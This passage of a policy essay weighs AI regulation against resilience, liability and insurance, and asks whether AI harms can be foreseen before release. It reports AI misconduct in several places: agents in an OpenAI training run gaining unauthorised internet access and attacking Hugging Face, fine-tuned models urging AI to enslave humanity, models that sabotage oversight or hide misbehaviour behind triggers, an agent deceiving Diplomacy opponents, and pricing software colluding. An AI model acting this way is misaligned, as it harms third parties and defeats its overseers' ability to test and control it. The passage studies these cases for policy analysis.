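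Even if all these writers are right that regulation slows progress, it doesn't follow that regulation raises risk. A rule that delays an AI photo editor by a year deprives its users of better pictures for that year but doesn't change anyone's chance of being hurt. In the expression *H* = *n* × *p* × *L*, a rule that reduces the number of risky steps lowers expected harm unless something else changes. To raise risk, a rule must therefore make each step more likely to go wrong, make the damage worse when one does, or prolong some other danger, such as a disease that a delayed drug would have cured. The popular argument that strict rules would give China the lead in AI is about rivalry between states, and doesn't by itself show that regulation slows progress or raises risk.

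### Wildavsky on trial without error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended the safety claim most fully, above all in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He used "trial without error" to describe a policy that bars people from trying a technology until they have shown it will do no harm. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. Within days, Wildavsky (1979) explained in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the magazine *American Scientist*, why the accident had not changed his mind.

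Wildavsky argued that people learn by trial and error. Scientists advance by discarding hypotheses that fail, and voters by removing officials who fail. Engineers' early models are rarely reliable, but each generation removes faults that the previous one revealed. On this view, products become safer through use and are seldom safe at launch, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected. He thought the steam engine would never have survived a demand for guarantees in advance.

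Wildavsky also argued that such guarantees are expensive. Anyone who wants to prove that no harm will occur must rule out one hypothetical danger after another, and far more dangers can be imagined than have ever appeared. The money spent on this cannot be used to deal with surprises. High costs also drive out small organisations, and Wildavsky expected the few large ones that remain to respond to a surprise late and all in the same mistaken way.

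Wildavsky accepted that heavy precaution makes a significant accident less likely. But he thought any accident that still happened would be more likely to become a catastrophe, because society would have fewer resources and less variety with which to respond. In the expression, *p* falls and *L* rises. If precaution halves *p*, expected harm rises only if *L* more than doubles. Wildavsky's letter gives no figures, so his reasoning shows that precaution can backfire but not that it usually does.

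He also rejected the compromise of being conservative about the worst dangers. He argued that a risk assessment already accounts for both probability and severity, so adding a further margin would count the severity twice. This is a fair point when the estimates are sound, but estimates of emergent harms are mostly guesses, and a margin for the chance that a guess is wrong doesn't count anything twice.

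Wildavsky wanted some prevention as well as repair after the event. His *Anticipation Versus Resilience* defines anticipation as a central effort to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, for example by forbidding the sale of a drug. Its example of resilience is an industry that can create new drugs for new diseases. In his letter, he asked for a balance between the two, and especially for variety. He was content to let nuclear power compete with other energy sources, but would have wanted to limit it if it had looked likely to dominate. A follower of Wildavsky might worry for the same reason about an economy that runs on two or three AI models, even if nobody regulated them.

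The argument is strongest against rules that demand proof of safety, such as the "unlawfulness by default" that Malgieri and Pasquale proposed. Few AI laws go that far. California's SB 53, for example, doesn't require developers to prove that a model is harmless. *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), an essay on a technology policy blog, grants that the precautionary principle is not always as rigid as its critics suggest. Against milder duties, Wildavsky's case depends on a more modest observation from *Searching for Safety* that when new things cost more to try, people try fewer of them, and the old hazards continue to do harm. The size of that effect depends on how much it costs to comply with a particular duty.

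### How a rule could make people less safe

Developers can learn things from small, early failures that no study would reveal. Thierer (2022), in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, expects most algorithmic failures to be mundane and hard to foresee. A regulator who tries to anticipate them will therefore restrict some harmless products and miss some harmful ones. This argument supports the safety claim only if the failures are small, someone notices them and traces the cause, and the lesson still holds for the next, more capable system. The booksellers' runaway prices did little harm and were easy to notice and explain. A slight bias in hiring software might go unnoticed for years, and developers may learn little from an older model's faults about a newer model with a new capability.

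For regulation to reduce learning, it also has to prevent the failures that developers would learn from. A ban or a long wait for approval does this, but requiring staged release allows small failures while preventing large ones. Requiring developers to report incidents may even increase learning, because they can then study each other's mistakes.

A rule that makes society poorer could also cause deaths that nobody connects with it. Wildavsky held that "wealthier is healthier", and the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* gives his reasons: richer people can buy healthier food, live in safer neighbourhoods and see doctors more often. He proposed as a minimum test that a rule must prevent more deaths than it causes.

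Whether a rule saves lives overall then depends on how much lost income leads to one early death. Suppose that each year a rule prevents 10 deaths and costs the economy $1 billion. If one person dies early for each $50 million of lost income, the rule causes 20 deaths, more than it prevents. If the figure is $200 million, it causes only five. Econlib, an economics website, treats it as a pattern without exception that people in rich countries are on average far healthier than people in poor ones. But that comparison can't provide the figure, because rich countries also tend to have better hospitals, cleaner water and stricter safety rules. The number of deaths also depends on who loses the money, and a fall in a frontier developer's profits would probably do little to anyone's health.

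Rules can also delay technology that protects people. An article from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, lists blood transfusions, MRI scans and air bags among inventions that bring small risks and reduce larger ones. Thierer's 2014 book gives the example of driverless cars. More than 30,000 people were dying each year on American roads, and researchers believed driver error was the main cause of over 90% of crashes. If driverless cars could prevent even a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 3,000 preventable deaths.

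Regulation raises risk in this way only if the rule holds back the protective use and the protection would arrive before any new danger from the same technology. An AI model that finds security holes helps owners repair their software and helps intruders break into it, so the outcome depends on who gets the model first and how quickly owners can make repairs. A rule that gave defenders early access might do better than a ban or an immediate general release. Regulation can also speed up protection, as when US federal law required air bags in new cars.

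A restriction may push people towards something worse. According to Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political writers, Wildavsky warned that banning slightly toxic chemicals with long records of use might lead manufacturers to replace them with chemicals they knew much less about. Strict rules for chatbots that companies host could similarly send some users to open-weight models that no company monitors. A rule may also create a hazard itself. Reason criticises the GUARD Act, a Senate bill that would keep AI companions away from minors. To comply, companies would have to verify every chatbot user's age, for example from a government identity document or biometric data. The EFF has warned that each conversation could then be traced to a named person. A leak of those records would be irreversible. The bill would raise the overall risk only if that danger outweighed the harm to children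 that the bill would prevent.

Compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. A rule that costs every developer $2 million a year would take 20% of revenue from a company with sales of $10 million, but 0.02% from one with sales of $10 billion. Thierer argues that such costs raise barriers to entry, and that established companies often exploit fears about new technology to defend their older products. These companies may also capture the regulator, so that the agency comes to serve the companies it oversees.

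All of this damages competition, but it damages safety only if the remaining market is more dangerous. That could happen if everyone depended on the same few models, or if a captured agency approved systems it had not properly examined. However, a handful of developers may be easier to inspect and may feel less pressure to hurry. Legislators can reduce the imbalance by placing most requirements on the largest companies, as Utah's HB 286 tried to do.

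Paperwork might displace safety work. Thierer quotes Philip K. Howard, a critic of excessive law, who complains that people facing legal risks "focus on avoiding error" instead of learning by trial and error. Howard was describing American life in general, and the effect inside an AI company would depend on staffing. If a laboratory has 20 safety engineers and a rule keeps five of them busy full time with documents, its safety work falls by a quarter unless it hires more people. But if the laboratory was barely testing its models before, a duty to document tests may lead it to test them more.

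More safety work does not always help. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky asked whether adding safety measures improves safety. An extra device can fail or give an operator one more signal to misread.

Finally, limits on AI development may lead to a sudden jump in capability when they are lifted, which opponents of pausing AI call an overhang. Suppose a law freezes the size of training runs for three years, while better chips and methods double what a given budget can buy each year. When the freeze ends, developers can move in one step to a training run eight times as large. They will have skipped the intermediate models and any lessons from those models' failures.

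The overhang argument assumes that chips and methods keep improving during the freeze, that the freeze ends abruptly, and that developers would have learned more from the intermediate models than from three years of research on existing ones. A law that also slowed the accumulation of chips, or raised the limit in stages, would produce a smaller jump. The argument has little bearing on duties to test and report, because they don't impose a freeze.

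### Errors that nobody can learn from

People can learn from an error only if they survive it and can still correct it. Suppose each release of a certain kind of system carries a 1% chance of a disaster from which society cannot recover. Over 50 releases, the chance of such a disaster is about 39%. If it came on the fiftieth, the 49 safe releases before it would have looked like evidence that the practice was sound, and nobody could apply the lesson afterward.

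Trial and error can kill people even when society as a whole survives. After a bridge collapses, a country can learn to build a better one, but that doesn't help the people who were crossing it. Trial and error is easier to justify when the people at risk have agreed to it.

Resilience also has limits against harms that are hard to contain. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* treats AI as a case where making a disaster less likely may work better than improving society's ability to recover from one.

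Both Wildavsky and Thierer concede part of this. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined a society that believed the slightest error might spread and cause catastrophe. Such a society, they wrote, would need to "anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". They did not say that any actual technology fitted this description. Wildavsky's 1979 letter recommends precautions against "the most likely or most dangerous" evils and relying on resilience for the rest. The publisher of *Searching for Safety* also says he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, although he thought resilience was usually the better strategy.

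Thierer's exception is more explicit. In 2014 he accepted that the law sometimes forbids experiments to avoid catastrophic harm to people or the environment, and called such cases extremely rare. In the 2016 edition he supported "at least a light version" of the precautionary principle against "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic harm", and mentioned limits on owning uranium and bazookas. In 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he applied the exception to AI. He thought autonomous weapons met the test and some police profiling software might, but the vast majority of AI technologies did not.

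This concession removes much of the disagreement. Advocates of precaution have little reason to demand a licence for a photo editor, and Thierer does not defend the freedom to experiment with a weapon that could start an epidemic. The two sides still disagree about which models could cause irreversible catastrophe. If they agreed that a particular model could, they would be arguing about what form the safeguards should take.

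### Who must prove the danger

Thierer's exception can be read broadly or narrowly. The 2016 edition lists the properties of harm that would justify precaution as if a danger needed all of them, and a table adds that the harm should be "highly probable". The 2022 essay joins a similar list with "or" and includes direct threats to life and limb. The exception would cover many medical AI systems if one property were enough. If a danger needs every property, including high probability, the exception may exclude the epidemics that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts considered. Such epidemics would be physical, catastrophic and irreversible, but the experts thought them improbable in any one year, even without added safeguards.

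Requiring a high probability of harm can lead regulators to put the smaller risk first. If one product has a 60% chance of causing $10 million in damage and another has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion, the expected losses are $6 million and $100 million. Yet a regulator who acts only on probable harms would restrict the first product and not the second. Thierer's own example of uranium doesn't fit the requirement either. Governments limit who may have it because one bomb would be terrible, without first establishing that a typical buyer is likely to build one.

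He wants critics of AI to prove the risk with cost-benefit analysis, and would usually have governments exhaust the alternatives before imposing preemptive rules. Asking for such proof is reasonable where records of past losses exist. For an emergent harm, nobody has the figures, so whichever side carries the burden of proof will tend to lose. Wildavsky complained that innovators cannot prove that no harm will ever occur. Critics who must prove an unprecedented danger face a similar difficulty, and theirs is worse because the developer holds the model, the test results and the records of use.

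The law could require developers to run certain tests for dangerous capabilities and disclose the results, while requiring the government to prove that those results justify a restriction. Thierer's presumption in favour of innovation would still apply to the restriction, but critics could argue from test results instead of hypothetical scenarios. The tests would cost money and might miss dangers, but a developer could complete them without having to prove that its system poses no danger.

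The standard of proof would remain in dispute. Londoño wants narrow rules with a clear threshold for catastrophic risk, and he worries about arbitrary executive power. A fixed threshold, such as the number of computing operations in Utah's bill, is easy to check and leaves officials little discretion. However, it may exclude some dangerous models and include many that are not dangerous. Rules could match the danger more closely if officials judged each model on its own evidence, but that would give them more of the discretion Londoño distrusts.

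## The case for resilience, liability and insurance over prior restriction

A hospital that repairs the security holes in its software is safer whether the next intruder is a teenager, a foreign spy or an AI agent, and no one first has to prove that a particular model is dangerous. Supporters of resilience therefore want governments to pay for such defences before they restrict what AI companies may release. Supporters of liability want developers to pay for the damage they cause. In *H* = *n* × *p* × *L*, resilience mainly lowers *L*, the damage when something goes wrong, while liability lowers *p* if it gives developers a reason to take more care.

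### Restricting access to AI models

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, regard AI as a "normal technology" whose economic effects will spread slowly. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue against what they call extraordinary government interventions for AI safety. Such interventions have some or all of three features. They may restrict an activity because of harm that is anticipated but not yet demonstrated. They may limit the freedom of people not directly responsible for the harm, as when a company may not release a useful tool because criminals might misuse it. And they may bypass the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

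On this test, a law like California's SB 53 is fairly ordinary, because the legislature passed it and it doesn't stop developers from releasing anything. Kapoor and Narayanan also regard voluntary testing before release as a mild measure. They mainly oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous capabilities scarce by controlling who can obtain capable models.

They call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single barrier. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and governments could enforce it only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since the core techniques are public and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to the models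 that companies host, and perhaps what researchers publish. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, the barrier could fail suddenly, and the damage would be worse if society had neglected its other defences.

By this argument, restriction gives defenders only a little more time, but that time may still be valuable. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders longer to prepare. A few months help a lot if a bank can repair its software in a week, but do very little for a hospital with nobody to do the repairs.

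### Defences outside the laboratory

Kapoor and Narayanan would spend money on defending systems that could be attacked. They want security experts to use AI to probe schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government systems for weaknesses, so that the owners can fix them before an intruder finds them. They would also extend bug bounties, which are payments to people who report security holes, beyond technology companies' products.

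Their biological proposals rely on the fact that someone who has read how to make a pathogen must still buy materials, get access to specialised equipment and acquire skills that are hard to learn from a text. Governments could therefore track dangerous materials, have companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, and look for gaps in the defences by asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help.

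An invented example shows why several barriers help. Suppose an attacker has to learn a method, obtain materials, access equipment and master the technique, with an even chance of managing each. The attempt has a one in 16 chance of success. If AI ensures that the attacker can learn the method, the chance rises to one in eight. Screening that halves the chance of obtaining the materials brings it back to one in 16. However, this assumes that AI helps with only one step. Models that match expert virologists at troubleshooting experiments could also help an attacker master the technique. If AI removed that barrier too, the chance would return to one in eight, even with screening.

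The main weakness of this programme is political. Congress would have to legislate and provide funds, agencies would have to cooperate, and someone would have to build early-warning systems and get information quickly to thousands of organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government's record on resilience is "underwhelming". The government has taken no concrete action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides of the debate support. They think this explains the appeal of restricting AI companies, which a president can do alone and which puts the burden on the companies that create the risk.

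Given this admission, Kapoor and Narayanan's argument supports replacing restrictions with defences, but it does not support dropping restrictions without funding those defences.

### Dangers that developers do not know about

The essay is a reply to Derek Thompson, an American journalist who accepts the authors' view of the labour market but thinks AI's dangers make the technology abnormal. In their account, he argues that AI systems develop capabilities even their developers do not know about, and that this could compel the government to stop companies from selling products it considers too dangerous.

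Kapoor and Narayanan answer that Thompson is vague about the restrictions he has in mind, and that society has absorbed startling capabilities before. For years, programs called fuzzers have found security holes at a scale no human could match by feeding unusual inputs to software until it fails. Anyone could download them, but they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than intruders do. Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that such transitions are painless. They recall that after internet worms appeared, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

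Fuzzers show that defenders can cope with a very powerful tool when they know what it does and have it themselves. Thompson is concerned about a capability that nobody has noticed, which defenders cannot practise against. General defences still help if the new capability has to work through a familiar route, such as a computer network or an order for DNA.

Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, start from a similar premise to Thompson's and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They are legal scholars at Arizona State University, and they think governments should rely more on resilience because officials cannot predict the risks of new technologies but can still prepare to respond to them. One of their examples is nanomaterials. The models that scientists use to predict the toxicity of common chemicals fail for most of these materials, whose effects also depend on their size and surface.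 Even for better-known toxic compounds, such as furans and dioxins, risk estimates based on the same experimental evidence can differ 1,600-fold depending on the assumptions used.

Some of the tools Marchant and Stevens propose would help officials notice problems and change their approach, such as periodic reviews, laws that expire unless legislators renew them, and monitoring of products after sale. Others would put resources in place, including stockpiles, backup systems, kill switches and proof that a company can pay for the damage it might do. Several of these would be duties for developers, who have to build a kill switch before they need it and might not do so unless the law requires it. This longer list would therefore impose some costs on AI companies, although Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience imposes none.

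Marchant and Stevens want governments to combine resilience with precaution, liability and conventional risk analysis, and to rely less on precaution where resilience is sound. They concede that the case for precautionary regulation is "much stronger" when the likely risks are serious and irreversible. Thierer makes a similar exception to permissionless innovation, and in both cases there is still disagreement about which AI models the exception covers.

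### Negligence and strict liability

Courts impose liability after the damage, but a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. The strength of that reason depends on the liability standard. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, a report on a Washington panel about rogue AI agents, gives the usual elements of a negligence claim: the company had a duty of care, it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that failure caused a legally recognised injury. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm even if it was careful. DT Next's editorial *Product liability* compares this to owning a tiger. If it bites a neighbour, the owner pays, however well he trained or guarded it.

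In ideal conditions, negligence and strict liability lead a company to take the same precautions. Suppose a $1 million safeguard cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 3% to 1%. Under negligence, installing it reduces the company's expected costs from $3 million to $1 million, because a company that took the precaution owes nothing if an accident still happens. Under strict liability, the company must pay for the accident even if it installed the safeguard, so its expected costs fall from $3 million to $2 million.

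Negligence and strict liability lead to different results when a court can't tell what reasonable care would have been. After an emergent harm, a developer can plausibly argue that nobody could have foreseen it, and a victim may be unable to name the precaution the developer should have taken. Negligence then leaves the loss with the victim. Strict liability moves it to the developer, which is better placed to look for unknown faults and to decide whether to run a risky system at all. But careful developers also pay for accidents they could not have prevented, and some may hold back products whose benefits would have gone mostly to other people.

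The evidence that liability makes companies safer is mixed. According to the DT Next editorial, lawsuits forced the makers of cars, aeroplanes, tobacco and opioids to make their products safer or restrict access to them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites research in which more liability sometimes had little or no effect on product safety. One reason is that customers already avoid products they know to be dangerous. Trout expects liability to matter more when the victims never bought the product. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it did not pay for his research.

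### What the CLAIM Act would change

The Trump administration has embraced liability as an alternative to new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks consider existing liability law more effective than new regulation. In October 2026 the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents at once and remedy any harm, but did not say what would happen if they failed to.

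Existing law may not cover the cases that worry people most. The main American hacking statute requires proof of intent (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026), which is hard to show when an agent acted on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, pointed out that current law might hold nobody responsible if an agent does something that would be criminal for a person to do. It is also unclear who should pay. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists the model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the user who gave it the task. One large AI provider's terms now make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The White House's legislative framework would narrow liability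 further by shielding developers from state penalties for misuse by third parties.

Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026. According to the National Law Review, the act would create a federal right to sue a developer whose AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. The act would not override state law. Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

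The draft would therefore close the gap Weil described, since a developer could no longer escape liability by showing that no human intended the act. But it would not cover every emergent harm. Asking $23 million for a biology book is lawful, so people who lost money in a larger version of the booksellers' pricing spiral might have no claim.

Other proposals limit liability differently. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, keeps a fault-based standard and covers only hacking, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has a model bill that would impose strict liability on frontier developers only for catastrophic harm (*strict liability model bill one pager*, 2026).

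| Standard | Who would pay | What would make them liable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Whoever breached a duty of care | Lack of reasonable precautions, which caused the injury |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | For developers, lack of reasonable safeguards when they knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack |
| CLAIM Act draft | Developers | Harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person |
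| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm from their model, with no defect to prove |

### The company that cannot pay

None of these standards can make a company pay more than it owns. Suppose that, in a given year, a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion.

But the most that the company can lose is its own $10 billion, so it faces expected damages of at most

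0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million.

The other 99% of the expected loss falls on the victims, or on taxpayers if the government steps in. Suppose a $200 million safeguard would halve the risk for that year. It would save society $5 billion in expected harm but save the company only $50 million, so the company has no financial reason to install it. Replacing negligence with strict liability doesn't help, because the company still can't pay more than its assets are worth.

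Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Trout reports strong evidence from studies of environmental damage that companies take less care when they could not pay for the consequences. He also describes a possible exception, in which a company that might go bankrupt spends money on safety because it would otherwise lose the same money to its victims. This effect weakens as the probability of an accident falls, so it offers little reassurance about rare catastrophes.

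### When insurance adds discipline

Insurance can turn part of a remote loss into a bill the company has to pay now. If the law made it carry $50 billion of cover, an insurer that aimed only to break even would charge about $500 million for the year. Halving the risk would cut the premium by $250 million, which is more than the $200 million cost of the safeguard.

This works only if the insurer can see the safeguard and charges less because of it. Otherwise insurance may increase the risk of harm, because a company takes less care when someone else will cover its losses (moral hazard). Trout judges insurance by whether the insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh this effect. An insurer can make the company bear part of each loss, inspect its work, attach conditions to the policy or refuse coverage. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates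 how cars perform in crashes. But insurers in other markets have underpriced risks to win customers, and some have encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information.

Trout expects insurance to do the most good against rare disasters that injure people other than a company's customers. One of his examples is an AI model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Developers have little reason to buy this cover voluntarily, because most of the losses would fall on others, so he wants the law to require cover for catastrophic risks. He would prefer the insurer to be a specialised mutual owned by the few major developers it covers, and the law would bar each developer from using its own insurance company. An insurance mandate is a rule that applies before any harm occurs, so a government that imposed one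 would still be regulating developers.

It would also have to work without data, because no insurer has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the 1% in the example. If the insurer guessed 0.1%, the premium would be only $50 million, and the safeguard would again cost more than it saved. Even with a perfect estimate, the $50 billion of coverage would pay for only a twentieth of the harm. Panelists at the Washington event discussed mandatory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law under which nuclear operators buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund. That could raise the amount available to victims, but compensation can't undo an irreversible harm.

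### Harm that starts inside a developer

Resilience works best when misusing a model requires getting past a physical or institutional barrier. A company that sells DNA can refuse a suspicious order, and a bank can block a fraudulent payment. Outsiders have fewer chances to intervene when the problem starts in a developer's own training or testing.

Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation said at a Washington panel that OpenAI's agents used a software package manager as a message board during a training run, gained unauthorised access to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a repository for AI models and datasets. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright, OpenAI said that a research model it used only internally was mainly responsible. No criminal had misused the model. Because OpenAI had not released it, a law that required tests only before release would not have prevented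 the attack. Preventing it would have taken better isolation and monitoring inside the company.

The case also weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's objection that restricting developers can burden companies not directly responsible for harm, because here the company's own agents attacked a stranger. If a legislature responded by requiring developers to isolate agents during training, the rule would have none of the three marks of an extraordinary intervention, since it would go through the normal process, address a demonstrated harm, and apply to the party responsible for it.

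Kapoor and Narayanan write about misuse, but a defender of resilience can extend their argument to escaped AI agents. An agent that escapes still has to break into something, and a well-protected target is harder to break into whether the attacker is a person or an agent. Those defences would also protect people from developers in countries that never adopted the rule. Liability can give a company a financial reason to isolate its agents, an internal precaution that public defences cannot provide.

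The Hugging Face case partly supports this reply. Mehta said that the company repelled the attack, although OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. A technology company is also better prepared than most targets. Kapoor and Narayanan count schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems still under-defended. After a large enough attack on those, the developer might not have the money to compensate the victims.

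## Whether AI harms can be foreseen before release

Requiring developers to test a model before release makes people safer only if the tests find flaws. The $2 million test in the earlier invented example caught a serious flaw half the time, but it would have been worth its price to society even if it had caught the flaw only slightly more than one time in five. Tests may not reach even that rate for emergent harms, because people don't write tests for harms they haven't predicted. Still, testers sometimes find problems they weren't looking for.

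### Sudden new capabilities

In 2022 Jason Wei, then at Google, and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which described abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that seemingly could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper called these abilities emergent. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until the model reached 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, tests on today's model reveal little about what the next one will be able to do.

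Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came largely from how researchers scored the answers. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, one of which gave no credit unless the whole answer was right. If a model gets each symbol of a ten-symbol answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10. As *p* rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, so steady improvement on each symbol can look like a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and his coauthors gave partial credit, the curves became much smoother.

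Later work supported parts of both accounts. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that, even on smoother scores, models did no better than guessing at some tasks until their overall error in predicting text fell below a certain point. Schaeffer and other colleagues reported the same year that multiple-choice results remain hard to predict because they depend on the probability a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. All-or-nothing scores are often the relevant ones for safety, since an intruder who completes only nine of the ten steps needed to break in does not get in.

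A recent forecast by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, shows that AI harms are still hard to foresee before release. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Its later GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, broke in on every run it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs.

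Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were on duty, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The result therefore doesn't mean that these models can break into any well-defended company. But specialists who test frontier models were wrong about what would happen within the year. They had seen the general direction, since AISI had found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was getting faster. Forecasters can apparently tell that a kind of danger is growing but not which model will bring it, which is a reason to test each model.

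Better scoring doesn't reveal an ability that nobody tests for. Kolt points out that researchers observe only the capabilities they measure, and gives the example of an AI agent that learned to play the strategy game Diplomacy and unexpectedly learned to deceive its human opponents.

### Emergent misalignment

New capabilities usually appear in areas that developers are already trying to improve. In *Emergent Misalignment*, however, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported misalignment, or behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want, that seemed unrelated to the training task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the existing model further, on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. When the researchers then asked the model about unrelated subjects,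 some of its answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the misalignment rate was about 20% on eight questions that the original researchers had picked for their striking answers, but 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. A model fine-tuned on secure code didn't become misaligned. Neither did one fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class, so insecure code alone can't explain the result. In another version, the misbehaviour appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found a well-behaved model.

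The researchers found the effect by accident. Owain Evans, who led the work, said that before publication they asked other researchers to rate a list of possible results, and that those researchers found the real ones highly surprising.

Others soon reproduced the effect in new settings. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Rewarding a model for wrong answers had the same effect. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks showed more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. However, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites later work that did find broad misalignment after models cheated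 in a company's production training. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning an open-weight Llama model on risky financial data raised its misalignment rate from zero to 40.7%.

The largest replication makes the effect look less general. Schreiber and Goldstein evaluated more than a million responses and confirmed the original finding in GPT-4o. But of 12 open-weight models, only two became misaligned consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in one of two runs. Misalignment also came late in training, after the model had mostly learned its task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the intended skill. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that the results are sensitive to superficial features of the data. For example,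 misaligned models' apparent recovery after a handful of good examples was largely due to those examples differing in length from the bad ones.

This makes emergent misalignment look manageable now that it has been discovered, but a developer in 2024 had no reason to stop training early to prevent a fault that nobody had seen. Developers can now check for it just by asking a model a few dozen questions unrelated to its training, provided they look at more than the average result. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that a low overall rate of misalignment can hide large changes in particular behaviours.

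Developers would save more if they could predict the problem before training. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a certain model on certain data would make a certain failure, such as flattery or deception, significantly more common. On a balanced set of questions, where guessing would be right half the time, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Anthropic's Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time. A purpose-built system reached 69.7%. It combined ratings from an AI agent that read the training data with how often each failure had appeared in earlier experiments and how often the model already misbehaved. The system was still wrong about three times in ten, and the researchers measured misbehaviour only with multiple-choice questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues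 (2026) also found that a model's internal state before fine-tuning partly predicts its misalignment afterwards.

Training data can make a model misaligned even when a person reading the data would see nothing wrong with it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and researchers removed any with bad associations, such as 666. Training on what remained could still make another model misaligned. If a law required inspectors to read training data, they would miss this problem, but tests on the finished model might catch it.

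### Harms that need more than one agent

Testing one model at a time cannot reveal a harm that arises only between models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides such failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together. In conflict, agents with different goals damage each other or bystanders. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete. The paper also describes conditions that make these failures more likely, including feedback loops between agents, competitive pressure that favours aggressive agents, and groups of agents with abilities or goals that no single member has.

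Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied local German markets with two competing petrol stations, inferring from price movements which stations had adopted pricing software. Profit margins didn't change when one station adopted it but rose substantially when both did, which may reflect collusion. Testing the software at a single station would not have revealed this effect.

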